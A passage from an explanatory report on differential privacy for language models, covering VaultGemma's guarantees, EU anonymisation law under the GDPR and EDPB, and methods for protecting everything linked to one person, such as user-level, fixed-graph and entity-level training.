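The 1% rate is also less reliable than it looks. Six prompts and ten names give only 60 different queries, and the model always gave its most probable answer, so repeating a query returned the same answer. The 200 queries therefore produced at most 60 distinct answers. A useful comparison would count how often a model that had never trained on the relevant pages produces a match. Lukas and colleagues subtracted such matches in their extraction experiments.

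Even if VaultGemma learned these details from its training data, they are someone's work contact details, which a council may well publish on many pages. Google had also filtered some personal information out of the data, so the details that remain are probably more public than average. Nobody has yet shown VaultGemma revealing a private fact such as a diagnosis. Testing for that would require finding people whose private facts recur in the training data, which outsiders can't do.

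### Checking the guarantee from outside

The argument from the hash relies on Google having implemented DP-SGD correctly, which outsiders cannot easily check. James Dreben, in *Two numbers from VaultGemma* (2026), lists six details missing from Google's public materials, including the clipping threshold, the sampling probability, the convention for scaling gradients, and the version of the accounting software. The sampling probability of 0.004% is therefore an estimate based on the dataset and batch sizes.

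An independent audit would not fill the gap either. The established methods insert test records before training begins and then measure how well an attacker can detect them, so auditors need the developer's cooperation. As of May 2026, Dreben found no mature method for auditing a finished model that someone else had pretrained privately.

Dreben attributes the argument over 0% and 7.6% to choosing tests after release. He thinks a developer should announce before release which tests it will accept as evidence about its privacy claims, much as researchers register in advance which outcomes a clinical trial will measure. Google could then hardly dismiss a bad result on a registered test, and critics could not present a bad result on an unregistered one as a broken promise. The proposal is sensible, but its value depends on which tests the developer registers. If Google had registered only its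 random sample, VaultGemma would have passed, and nobody would have examined its behaviour on repeated text.

### Since the release

No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared. Ramesh and colleagues in September 2026 and Noor and colleagues in November still used it as their example of a privately pretrained model. Google's follow-up work has concentrated on fine-tuning. In June 2026, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented JAX Privacy, the open-source library behind VaultGemma, as a tool for companies to fine-tune a model on their own data (*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*). They define the threat as the extraction of a particular fine-tuning dataset.

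Google's model card likewise recommends VaultGemma as a base for fine-tuning on sensitive data, on the grounds that the base model itself carries less risk. That is reasonable for the base model. Of the four models Noor and colleagues tested, VaultGemma was also the slowest to leak planted details after ordinary fine-tuning, with 6.3% recovered at 20 copies. Private pretraining may not be the reason, because Gemma 3, which Google pretrained without it, was almost as slow, at 7.7%.

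If Jane's company fine-tuned VaultGemma on its staff's emails, Google's ε of 2 would not cover the ten emails that mention her. The company would have to do the fine-tuning privately too, setting its own ε and deciding what counts as a record.

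## What data-protection law means by singling out and by anonymous

A company that trains a model with differential privacy has a legal incentive to call the result anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If the model built on the staff's emails counts as anonymous, the company needs no legal basis to use it, and Jane Doe has no right under the GDPR to object. If it doesn't, her diagnosis is health data, which the company may process only under specific exceptions.

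### Three tests from 2014

The GDPR's articles don't explain when a person is identifiable. Recital 26, one of the law's introductory remarks, comes closest by requiring organisations to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". Cohen and Nissim (2019) note in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* that "singling out" appears nowhere else in the regulation.

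Europe's data-protection authorities had already given a fuller account under an older directive, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). They named three risks:

- **Singling out** is the possibility of isolating some or all of the records that identify a person.
- **Linkability** is the ability to connect at least two records about the same person or group, in one database or in two.
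- **Inference** is the possibility of deducing one attribute from others with significant probability.

The authorities then rated the common techniques in a table, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Personal Data Anonymization and Pseudonymization in the EU* (2015) reprints. For differential privacy, they answered "may not" to whether each of the three risks remains.

Their caution was mostly about repeated questions. They pictured a data holder who keeps the database and gives noisy answers, which an attacker could combine. This concern largely goes away with a trained model, because the company releases it once and further prompts don't raise its ε. But ten emails about Jane in the training data weaken her privacy in a similar way, even with a single release.

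Record-level protection meets the singling-out test best. It limits how much anyone can learn from the model about whether the email about Jane's card was in the training data, which makes that email hard to isolate. It meets the linking test only in part. A model could connect Jane's Thursdays off, mentioned in one email, with her illness, mentioned in another, and the guarantee limits the effect of each email far more tightly than their combined effect. It meets the inference test only if the fact appears in one email, or in few enough emails for the chosen ε to protect it.

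### A mathematical version of singling out

Cohen and Nissim (*PNAS*, 2020) wanted a definition precise enough to prove that a method fails it. They imagine a dataset of n rows drawn independently from one probability distribution, with at most one row per person. A method M publishes something computed from the rows. The attacker sees only the publication and must produce a predicate, a yes-or-no condition such as "born on 15 March, vegan and speaks Dutch". The attacker isolates a row if exactly one row in the original data meets the condition.

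Isolation alone can't be the test, because an attacker who has seen nothing can often manage it. Among 365 people chosen at random, the condition "born on 15 March" fits exactly one with probability 37%. So the definition compares the attacker with someone who guesses without the publication. If a random row meets a condition with probability w, called its weight, the condition isolates a row by luck with probability

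n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1).

This baseline is about 37% at w = 1/n and close to zero for very rare conditions. M is secure against "predicate singling out" if no attacker using very rare conditions can do significantly better than the baseline.

Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy provides this security. The proof relies on a known property of differentially private methods, that a condition chosen by studying the output fits the actual data only a little better than it fits the population. On average, the share of rows that meet it is at most e^ε · w + δ. To isolate a row, the condition must fit at least one of the n rows, so the probability of isolation is at most

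n · (e^ε · w + δ).

Suppose a dataset has a million rows and an attacker picks a description that matches a random row with probability one in a billion. Without seeing any output, the attacker singles out a row 0.1% of the time. Seeing the output of a differentially private analysis with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹² raises that to at most 0.74%.

The bound includes the term n · δ, and the theorem assumes that δ shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. VaultGemma has about 12.7 billion sequences and a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so n · δ is about 1.4. The bound is therefore above 1 and gives no assurance, even if every sequence were about a different person. This is a weakness of the proof at this setting, not evidence that anyone can single out a sequence.

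k-anonymity can allow singling out, although the Article 29 Working Party concluded that it should not. This older technique blurs a table until every row looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Keeping the table useful means blurring it as little as possible, so it may describe a group of five people in such detail that hardly anyone else in the population fits. An attacker can add an unrelated condition that one person in five meets, such as a birthday in the first 73 days of the year. The combined condition fits exactly one of the five with probability 41%, while a condition this narrow written without seeing the table would almost never isolate anyone. Some versions are worse because they sort the rows and publish the first and last row of each group as a range, which reveals two real rows.

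Cohen and Nissim regard passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity. A single exact count passes, for example, but a modest number of them together can let an attacker isolate a row. They recommend using the test only to reject methods.

### When one person fills several rows

Assuming independent rows doesn't weaken a negative result. If k-anonymity can't prevent singling out in this simple setting, it can't prevent it in every setting. But the positive result on differential privacy relies heavily on this assumption, and Cohen and Nissim say that real data often violate it.

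In Jane's emails, the condition "mentions Jane Doe's MS" fits ten rows, so it isolates none of them. The definition therefore counts the attack as a failure, even though anybody who can state that condition knows her diagnosis. The 2014 wording is broader because it covers isolating "some or all records" about a person, and the authorities noted that one person may have several records. The condition "mentions the card for Jane" fits exactly one row, and differential privacy makes that condition hard to find.

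The second problem is that the model's assumptions about the distribution do not account for a private fact that recurs. If emails were independent and the expected number about Jane's illness were one, the chance of ten or more would be about one in nine million. If the distribution instead produced such emails ten times as often, the attacker would know about her illness from the start, because the definition gives the attacker complete knowledge of the distribution.

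Treating everything about one person as a single row would fix most of this, and the theorem would then apply to differential privacy that also uses the person as its unit. Some dependence between rows would remain, because an email about two people would belong to both of their rows.

### When an AI model counts as anonymous

In 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities should judge each model separately.

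The EDPB considers a model anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or not. Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for any data subject, considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Jane is a data subject here even though she wrote none of the emails, so the legal test applies equally to the people who contribute text and the people it describes.

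The EDPB also observes that models usually hold parameters representing statistical relationships, rather than records that anyone could directly isolate or link. People may be able to infer information from those parameters. This is a problem for record-level protection, which works best against singling out and worst against inference.

Suppose the company trains on its emails at a record-level ε of 2 and claims that the model is anonymous. The theorem supports this claim well for a colleague whose illness appears in a single email, because it keeps the chance that the model names a one-in-a-thousand illness below 1%. An authority might well call that chance insignificant, although the EDPB sets no numerical threshold. For Jane, the group-privacy bound guarantees almost nothing after ten emails. The conditions apply to any data subject, so a real risk to her alone would mean that the model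 is not anonymous.

The company could still try to show by experiment that the risk to Jane is small. The EDPB suggests testing for attacks such as membership inference, attribute inference, the reproduction of training text and the reconstruction of training data. The company might pass, since Noor and colleagues recovered no planted details from models trained with full DP-SGD. But passing is evidence of safety only against the attacks tried. For example, membership inference failed against the private court-case model of Lukas and colleagues, but the model still sometimes helped an attacker pick the right name.

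The EDPB lists differential privacy among the training choices that authorities should examine, and says that no item on its list is conclusive. Authorities should also read the company's records of its design, risk assessments and attack tests. If they can't confirm from those records that the measures work, they may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

A model for internal use may need less testing than a public one, because fewer people can attack it. But in Jane's case the internal users are her colleagues, who know her name and her days off, which could help them work out her illness from a hint. The opinion would still apply if the model attributed the wrong illness to Jane, because it also covers inaccurate personal data that a model infers.

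### The draft guidelines of 2026

In July 2026 the Board published *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft replacement for the 2014 opinion. Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft guidelines turn the three risks into three criteria, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

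The EDPB uses the word "record" for everything in the data that is known to relate to one person, even if it fills several rows of a table. Jane's ten emails would be one record in this legal sense but ten records for DP-SGD. The same information can also be in several people's records, so a colleague's email about Jane may be part of both the colleague's record and hers. A company that tells a regulator it has protected "every record" could easily mislead the regulator without meaning to.

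The inference criterion is the one most closely connected to differential privacy. An inference breaches it if the conclusion concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the person's data rather than on general knowledge. Where nobody can trace how a system reached a conclusion, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the output, one made from the original data and one made after removing the person's record. In its example, D contains data about John Smith and D′ is D without any data about him. If the inference about him works equally well from both versions, it comes from the population and not from his data.

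The EDPB's test makes nearly the same comparison as the definition of differential privacy, but it leaves out all the data about a person instead of a single record. Suppose a company's model completes "Jane Doe suffers from" correctly 60% of the time. A model trained without one of the ten emails that mention her does so 58% of the time, and a model trained without any of them 0.1% of the time. The record-level guarantee limits only the difference between 60% and 58%. The model fails the EDPB's test because that test compares 60% with 0.1%.

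In one of the draft's examples, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often default, and applies this to a new customer. The EDPB doesn't count this as a breach, because the conclusion comes from a general pattern. The same reasoning supports Dwork's side of the old dispute about the smoking study. The draft still protects Jane, because her diagnosis disappears from the model's answers when her data are removed.

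The comparison is expensive to run because the company would have to find every email about Jane and train a second model without them. Training is random, so it might need several models of each kind to measure the difference, and would then have to repeat the process for other employees. A differential privacy guarantee for whole people would limit the difference in all these comparisons in advance, provided that the company had linked the emails to the right people.

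The EDPB doesn't require an attacker to be certain, and success against one person in a large dataset can be enough. But the attacker must be confident enough to treat that person differently. In another of the EDPB's examples, a technique gets one employee's salary right but nobody can tell whose it is, so it doesn't breach the criterion. This may help private models whose output mixes a few real names with many false ones, as in the GPT-2 experiments. It helps less if the attacker already has a name and asks about that person directly.

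The draft applies the requirement to everyone in the data. If anonymisation works for some people and not for others, the organisation must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the two groups' data separately. An organisation can separate the rows of a table, but it has no practical way to separate the parameters that carry Jane's diagnosis from the rest of a language model.

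### Anonymous for whom

Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, concerned comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent to the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency. The agency passed some of the comments to the auditor Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data are not personal for everyone in every case, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But it judged the agency's duty to inform the commenters from the agency's position when it collected the comments, and the agency could identify them.

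The draft guidelines follow this approach, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). This is a change from 2014, when the Article 29 Working Party held that the results of differentially private queries remain personal data as long as the data holder keeps the original data.

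The change offers Jane's employer little, because the company knows who she is. A customer using the model might see only that someone takes Thursdays off for MS treatment, and have no realistic way of finding out who. But if the model also produces her name, the customer can identify her at once. If an organisation is reasonably likely to hand the data to someone who can identify the people in them, the EDPB treats the data as personal for the organisation as well. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download therefore has to consider whether journalists, former colleagues or criminals could identify people from it.

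In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, in its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. That would mostly help companies that receive data or models from others, and it would not make Jane's diagnosis anonymous for the employer that trained a model on it.

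### Stating the unit of privacy

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR's general test, but its standards agency, NIST, has advice on how to read a privacy claim, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The final guidelines by Near and Darais arrange the parts of a sound guarantee in a "differential privacy pyramid". According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's summary, the pyramid includes the unit of privacy alongside ε and δ.

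The advice is not binding, but it would improve the documents that European authorities read. For the company's model, a complete statement would include ε = 2 for each email, the value of δ, and the definition of neighbouring datasets. An authority could then work out how much the model can depend on any one email about Jane. To apply the EDPB's comparison, the authority would also need to know that there are ten emails about her.

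## Training methods that protect every record linked to one person

A developer can cover all of a person's records without relying on the group-privacy bound by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ in everything linked to one person. The reported ε then applies directly to that person. This requires more noise, less training data or both. How far it helps Jane Doe depends on which records the developer links to her, and most methods link a record to the person who wrote it.

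### Protecting everything one contributor wrote

User-level protection for language models goes back to 2017, when McMahan and colleagues defined neighbouring datasets as those that differ in all the examples of one user. Their algorithm treats a phone user much as DP-SGD treats a record. In each round it picks users at random and runs several training steps on each user's text alone, starting from the current model. It clips the resulting change in the model's parameters to a fixed maximum length, averages the clipped changes across users and adds noise in proportion to that maximum. One person's text can't move the model further than the clipping length in any round, however often they type a sensitive phrase.

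McMahan and colleagues tested this kind of training on public text from 763,430 users. Without privacy, the model guessed the next word correctly 17.5% of the time. The private model matched this at ε = 4.6 and a δ of one in a billion, but it needed an average of 5,000 users per round instead of 100, so training took about 60 times as much computation. Adding enough noise to lower ε to about 2 reduced accuracy to 16.3%. By their calculation, the same training on 100 million users would have lowered ε to 1.2 with no loss of accuracy.

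So user-level protection can reduce accuracy only slightly if there are enough users and enough computing power. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of protected units. Jane's company may have millions of emails, which is enough to protect each email, but a company with 3,000 employees has too few people for user-level protection.

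### Two ways to protect a sender

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of giving this guarantee when fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails, with the sender as the protected person.

The group-privacy method keeps at most k records from each sender before training. It then runs ordinary DP-SGD on the remaining records, with enough noise to hide any k of them together. User-wise DP-SGD instead draws a batch of senders at each step and takes some records from each. It averages the gradients of each sender's records and clips each average to the threshold C before adding noise.

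Suppose C is 1 and a sender has ten records that repeat one fact, each with a gradient of length 5 in the same direction. If all ten enter one batch under the group-privacy method, clipping shortens each gradient to 1, and together they move the sum by 10. The noise has to be large enough to hide that change. User-wise DP-SGD averages the ten gradients first, which gives a length of 5, and then clips the average to 1.

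The Enron training set had 240,173 records from about 18,000 senders. Chua and colleagues also used BookSum, a collection of book summaries. It doesn't include authors' names, so they protected all the records from one book. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| ε | Enron, group privacy | Enron, user-wise DP-SGD | BookSum, group privacy | BookSum, user-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
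| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| No noise, k = 10 | 19.53 | 18.64 | 25.62 | 24.12 |

User-wise DP-SGD did slightly better than group privacy in seven of the eight private comparisons. Group privacy was at a slight disadvantage because Chua and colleagues repeated records from senders who had fewer than k, which they acknowledge may have hurt the model. At least on the emails, the gap between either method and training without noise is far larger than the gap between the two methods.

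In the group-privacy method, a larger k brings in more varied text but requires more noise. On the Enron emails, with records chosen at random, perplexity at ε = 1 was 35.7 for k = 2, 34.3 for k = 5 and 35.2 for k = 10. At ε = 8, where the noise is weaker, k = 10 was best.

On BookSum, perplexity hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8. The training set covers about 180 books, far fewer than the tens of thousands of units that Ponomareva and colleagues recommend, so the private models may have learned very little from it.

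Chua and colleagues examined a method by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu that adds less noise when different users' average gradients are close together. The method can beat user-wise DP-SGD only if the distance between those gradients is less than about a tenth of C, but in both datasets the distance was about equal to C. The proof that it reduces noise assumes that everyone's records are independent draws from one source, and different senders' emails are apparently too dissimilar for that to hold.

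### What protecting senders does for Jane

Suppose the company trains with user-level protection at ε = 1 for each sender. Ten colleagues each wrote one email about Jane's illness, so the group formula applies to ten senders and gives ε = 10, which rules out almost nothing. If one colleague had written all ten emails, the ε = 1 guarantee would cover them together. Under user-level protection, the ε for Jane depends on how many people wrote about her instead of how many emails they wrote, and in her case the two numbers are equal.

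The two methods of Chua and colleagues differ more in how they protect Jane than the perplexity figures suggest. Under the group-privacy method with k = 10, the noise hides any ten records in the training set, whoever wrote them. The ten emails about Jane would then be covered at ε = 1, although nobody intended it. User-wise DP-SGD limits each sender's influence separately, so ten colleagues can together change the model ten times as much as one can, and Jane's ε is 10. In practice her exposure may be smaller, because averaging mixes each email about her with that colleague's other emails, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that.

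This accidental protection requires the company to choose which emails to keep without looking at their content and to use each one only once. The experiments did not meet the second condition. More than half of the Enron senders had fewer than ten records, so with k = 10 the program repeated their emails to fill the quota. An email about Jane from someone who had written only two would have appeared about five times. The protection also weakens once more than k emails mention her, and nobody counts those because the limit applies to senders.

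Even for the people who write the text, user-level protection depends on how accurately records are linked to them. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that one person may have two accounts and others may share one, so developers often protect an account identifier rather than a person. They consider true person-level protection essentially never possible in practice, since every record would need a unique, stable identifier for each real person associated with it. They add that small errors do limited damage. For example, someone with two accounts would have an ε of 2 instead of the promised 1.

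### Linking an email to everyone on it

Ganesh and colleagues, who proposed linking each email to its sender and all its recipients, describe a dataset as a hypergraph, a network in which each link can join any number of points. Here the points are people and the links are records. In their example, four people, here called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan, exchange five emails. Email 1 joins Alice and Bob, email 2 joins Alice, Bob and Carol, email 3 joins Bob and Dan, email 4 joins Carol and Bob, and email 5 joins Dan and Carol.

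Ganesh and colleagues compare three definitions of neighbouring datasets for such a network:

- Example-level privacy allows the text of a single email to change.
- Fixed-graph privacy allows the text of every email linked to one person to change at once, in any way. For Bob, that means emails 1 to 4. Email 5 stays the same, and so does the list of who is linked to which email.
- Node privacy removes a person together with every email linked to them. Without Bob, only email 5 remains.

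Under fixed-graph privacy, a company that trains a model on emails could tell any user that the model would be almost the same if different text replaced every email the user has ever sent or received. The guarantee holds even if all of those emails state the same fact about the user.

The definition treats the list of links as public, although Ganesh and colleagues advise keeping it confidential in practice. If Bob regularly exchanges emails with a cancer clinic, the link can reveal a good deal even without the text. Node privacy would also protect the link, but it is much harder to achieve. Existing algorithms for merely counting the links in such a network solve an optimisation problem with one variable per link. Training would require a similar calculation for every parameter at every step, which is far too slow even for a modest model.

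### Choosing which emails to keep

User-wise DP-SGD doesn't work when a record is linked to several people, because an email from Alice to Bob contributes to both people's average gradients. Ganesh and colleagues therefore select a subset of the emails in which no person is linked to more than k, and train on it using DP-SGD with enough noise to hide any k emails together. They call the selection step contribution bounding.

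When every record belongs to one person, it is easy to find the largest subset in which nobody has more than k records, because we can take any k records from each person. When records belong to several people, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof uses the independent set problem, in which some points are joined by lines and the goal is to choose as many points as possible without choosing two that are joined. Each point becomes an email, and each line becomes a person who is on the two emails at its ends. With k = 1, two emails can't both stay if anyone is on both, just as two joined points can't both be chosen, so a fast method for selecting emails would also solve the independent set problem quickly. Selecting emails remains hard even if we only need a fixed fraction of the maximum.

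Ganesh and colleagues use a greedy method instead. It sorts the emails by the number of people on them, fewest first, and keeps each email unless someone on it already appears in k kept emails. The example below applies the method to their five emails, with k = 2.

| Email, in order | People on it | Decision | Emails kept so far for Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Bob | keep | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
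| 3 | Bob, Dan | keep | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| 4 | Carol, Bob | drop, Bob has two | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| 5 | Dan, Carol | keep | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| 2 | Alice, Bob, Carol | drop, Bob has two | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

The program can keep at most three emails, because Bob is on every email except email 5. At k = 1, the number it keeps depends on how it breaks ties. If it starts with email 1, it can also keep email 5. If it starts with email 3, it can keep nothing else, since every other email includes Bob or Dan.

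That second case also shows why node privacy is difficult. The program drops email 5 only because email 3 has used up Dan's allowance. If Bob and his emails had never existed, it would have kept email 5. Bob's presence determines whether the company trains on an email between two other people, and in a large network, removing one person could set off a long chain of such changes. Ganesh and colleagues know of counterexamples to node privacy for their method but describe them as extremely brittle. They think a practical attack is quite unlikely and leave the question open.

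The greedy method also handles one email at a time, which is slow for very large collections. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, divide the work among many computers. In each round, the program selects the highest-ranked remaining emails for each person below the limit, up to the number that person has left, and keeps an email only if it was selected for everyone on it. With the five emails ranked from 1 to 5 and a limit of two, the program selects emails 1 and 2 for Alice and Bob, and emails 2 and 4 for Carol. It keeps emails 1 and 2. Alice and Bob have now reached their limits, so emails 3 and 4 drop out. In the next round, the program selects email 5 for both Carol and Dan and keeps it. The result again has three emails, but this time it includes the one with three people on it. Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe the algorithm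 but do not test it.

### What the selection costs

Ganesh and colleagues tried their method on abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, linking each abstract to all the paper's authors. Of 1.7 million abstracts in the training set, the greedy method kept 370,019 at k = 2 and 475,831 at k = 3. The method discarded more than two-thirds of the data in both cases because it excludes a paper if even one author has reached the limit.

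Very little of this loss is due to the greedy method. The true maximums for these two values of k were 374,663 and 482,128, and the greedy method found almost 99% of each. The difference raised the noise by at most 1.25% and the model's test loss by at most 0.25%. The solver used to compute the true maximums didn't finish for larger values of k.

They then fine-tuned BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to fill in missing words in the abstracts, at values of ε from 4 to 64. To imitate a developer with more computing power, they set the noise as if batches held up to 262,144 abstracts, four times the largest batch they used. The greedy method could repeat abstracts whose authors were still below the limit, which raised the number of training examples from 370,019 to 442,902 at k = 2. Repeating abstracts lowered the loss at every ε, probably because a larger training set needs less noise.

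The greedy method considers papers with few authors first, so it keeps too many of them. To measure the effect of this bias, Ganesh and colleagues trained another model with the same noise on a random subset of the same size, ignoring the limit per author. The model trained on the greedy selection was noticeably worse. They estimate that the bias did roughly as much damage as dividing ε by about 1.4 or more, for example training at ε = 5.7 when the budget allowed 8. Abstracts with many authors were at least as useful for training as a random sample.

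One fix is to alternate between papers with few authors and papers with many, but this leaves fewer papers in total. For the abstracts, keeping as many papers as possible gave the lowest loss. Alternating did help in a synthetic test that controlled how much the two kinds of record differed, so the better choice probably depends on the data. A similar problem arises in email collections, where the greedy method would almost never keep a message to the whole staff because it counts toward every employee's limit.

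The greedy method has another drawback for Jane because it considers emails between two people first. Someone discussing a colleague's illness is more likely to write to one person than to thirty, so the method could discard most of the harmless group announcements and keep the private conversations about her.

The method also can't easily use a recent improvement to private training, which adds noise that partly cancels out from one step to the next and usually gives a better model at the same ε. The strongest version requires dividing users into separate groups and training on one group at a time. With shared records, the developer would have to discard every email between people in different groups. Ganesh and colleagues therefore tested only a weaker version, and ordinary DP-SGD produced better results than it did on the abstracts at every ε they tested.

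### Patients with records at several hospitals

Researchers in federated learning had already encountered the difference between protecting data contributors and protecting the people the data describes. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains the model on its own records and sends only its changes to the model to a server, which combines them. These researchers call each participant a user, so user-level protection can mean hiding whether a whole hospital took part.

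*Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Marathe, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient who visits different hospitals for different ailments. Protecting single records or single hospitals would leave the patient's other records in the data. The paper defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one subject, meaning everything about that person at every hospital. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) describes the corresponding attack, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person is in the data and need not hold any of the actual records.

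Marathe and colleagues compared three methods:

- The group method finds the largest number of records that any patient has in a batch and adds enough noise to hide that many.
- Hierarchical gradient averaging combines all of a patient's gradients in the batch into one average, so that the patient counts as a single record.
- The bluntest method hides the effect of everything a hospital contributes in a batch.

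Each hospital needs to know only which of its own records belong to the same patient. Nobody has to match patients between hospitals, because the privacy accounting assumes the worst case, in which a patient has records at every hospital taking part in a round. Privacy losses then add up across hospitals as they do across training steps. As a result, with 16 simulated organisations, Marathe and colleagues had to cut the number of training rounds by a factor of 4, the square root of 16, from 100 to 25 in one experiment and from 200 to 50 in another.

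The experiments used ε = 4 on images of handwriting and lines from Shakespeare's plays. Protecting single records lowered performance by 8% on the handwriting and 22% on the plays, compared with training without privacy protection. The group method, which did best of the three, lowered it by a further 15% and 18%. Its noise was large because batches usually contained about three records from one subject. Distributing each subject's data more unevenly among the organisations raised that number to six and lowered accuracy on the handwriting to below 50%.

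Hierarchical averaging did worse than the group method, and its results on the plays were the worst of all. The noise depends on the subject with the most records, and the average Shakespeare character had 4,484. A later study, *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024), found that such averaging defended against attacks better than record-level protection. But it also reduced the model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing, so the defence is hard to judge.

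The experiments don't quite test whether the methods protect the people a text describes. Marathe and colleagues treated each writer in the handwriting data and each character in the plays as a subject, so each record was linked to whoever wrote or spoke it. When Horatio speaks about Hamlet, the line counts as Horatio's data, and deleting Hamlet's data leaves it in place. The definition would cover the line if somebody had linked it to Hamlet.

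### Linking records to the people they mention

The same is true of fixed-graph privacy. Its mathematics works with any list of links, and Ganesh and colleagues let whoever holds the data choose the list. But they assume that the links come from metadata, such as the sender and recipient fields of an email, and those fields don't link Jane to any of the ten emails. In the five-email example, if Dan tells Carol about Bob's surgery in email 5, the news stays there even if the text of all Bob's emails is changed. The selection doesn't help either, since the greedy method kept email 5 when k was 2.

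The company could add Jane to the list for every email that mentions her. At k = 2 the program would keep at most two of the ten emails, and the noise would hide both together. Unlike the other methods, this would limit the total number of records about her and give her a guarantee that covers them all.

Finding the emails that mention Jane is the difficult part. In the test that Lukas and colleagues cite, name-tagging software found between 77% and 93% of identifiers. If it finds each mention of Jane independently with a probability of 93%, it has a 48% chance of finding all ten. At 77%, the chance is 7%. Jane still has some protection if the software misses one, because the noise hides any k records, linked or not. With two linked emails and one missed email in the training set, and k = 2, the group formula gives Jane at most twice the stated ε. But mentions that software tends to miss,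 such as "my manager", may all be missed together, and then no limit applies to them.

Linking emails to people based on the text also weakens the theorem. Ganesh and colleagues can treat the selection as causing no privacy loss because it doesn't depend on what the emails contain. If the company links an email to Jane because it mentions her, changing its text could change the list of links, and so which emails the program keeps. The fixed-graph guarantee still holds if we regard the list as public, but the list now shows who wrote about Jane, which is something she would want to hide. The company would also have to compile an index of everyone its staff mention in their emails, which would itself be sensitive.

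Linking each record to more people also makes the selection stricter. An email in which a personnel officer mentions six employees would count toward the record limits of the officer, the six employees and every recipient. Personnel officers write many such emails, and nearly all of them would be excluded. This improves privacy, but a company that wants a model to help its personnel department would lose the text it needs most.

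Photographs raise the same difficulty. Cohen-Addad and colleagues mention a photograph of several people as a record with several owners, who are the people it shows. To link the photograph to them, somebody has to recognise their faces. For such cases, Ganesh and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer to assume a limit on the number of records per person, or to go back to linking each record to a single user.

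Attackers seem to have gone further than defenders in linking text to the people it describes. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) presents an attack that questions a language model to find out whether its training data covered a particular person or organisation. To build the test set, the researchers ran name-tagging software over web pages. They treated a page as centred on a person if that person's name was the first to appear in the text and overlapped with the page's title, and then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to help remove wrongly labelled names. This rule suits a biography, whose title is usually the person's name, but it would miss an email with the subject line "Cover for Thursday" that mentions Jane's treatment in its second paragraph. An attacker needs only a few well-chosen pages for a test, but Jane's company would need to find every record that mentions her to protect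 them all.

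## Training methods that protect names and sensitive passages

A developer who can't tell which people an email belongs to can instead protect what the emails contain. Neighbouring datasets then differ in a name, a listed secret or a few marked words. How much this helps Jane Doe depends on whether the datasets differ in all ten emails about her or in only one.

### Every sentence that contains a name

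*User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) combines protection for the people who write a text with protection for the names in it. Its neighbouring datasets differ in one user and one sensitive entity, which is a string such as a person's name, a place or a date. One of the two datasets lacks everything that user wrote and every sentence, by anyone, that contains the entity. If the entity is "Jane Doe" and ten colleagues mention her by her full name, all their sentences containing it disappear together, and the reported ε covers the whole change. User-level protection would count ten separate users and give her a weaker guarantee of 10ε.

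In each round, the training program randomly selects users and entities. In the GPT-2 experiments, each user had a 5% chance of selection and each entity a 50% chance, and the program trained on the chosen users' sentences that contained a chosen entity. It then clipped and averaged the users' changes to the model and added noise, as McMahan and colleagues had done.

Software first has to find the entities. Lai and colleagues used spaCy, a free language-processing toolkit, which found over 94% of the sensitive information that paid annotators marked. To cover the rest, they treat every sentence where spaCy finds nothing as an entity. If such a sentence does contain a name, the noise hides the sentence as it would any other entity.

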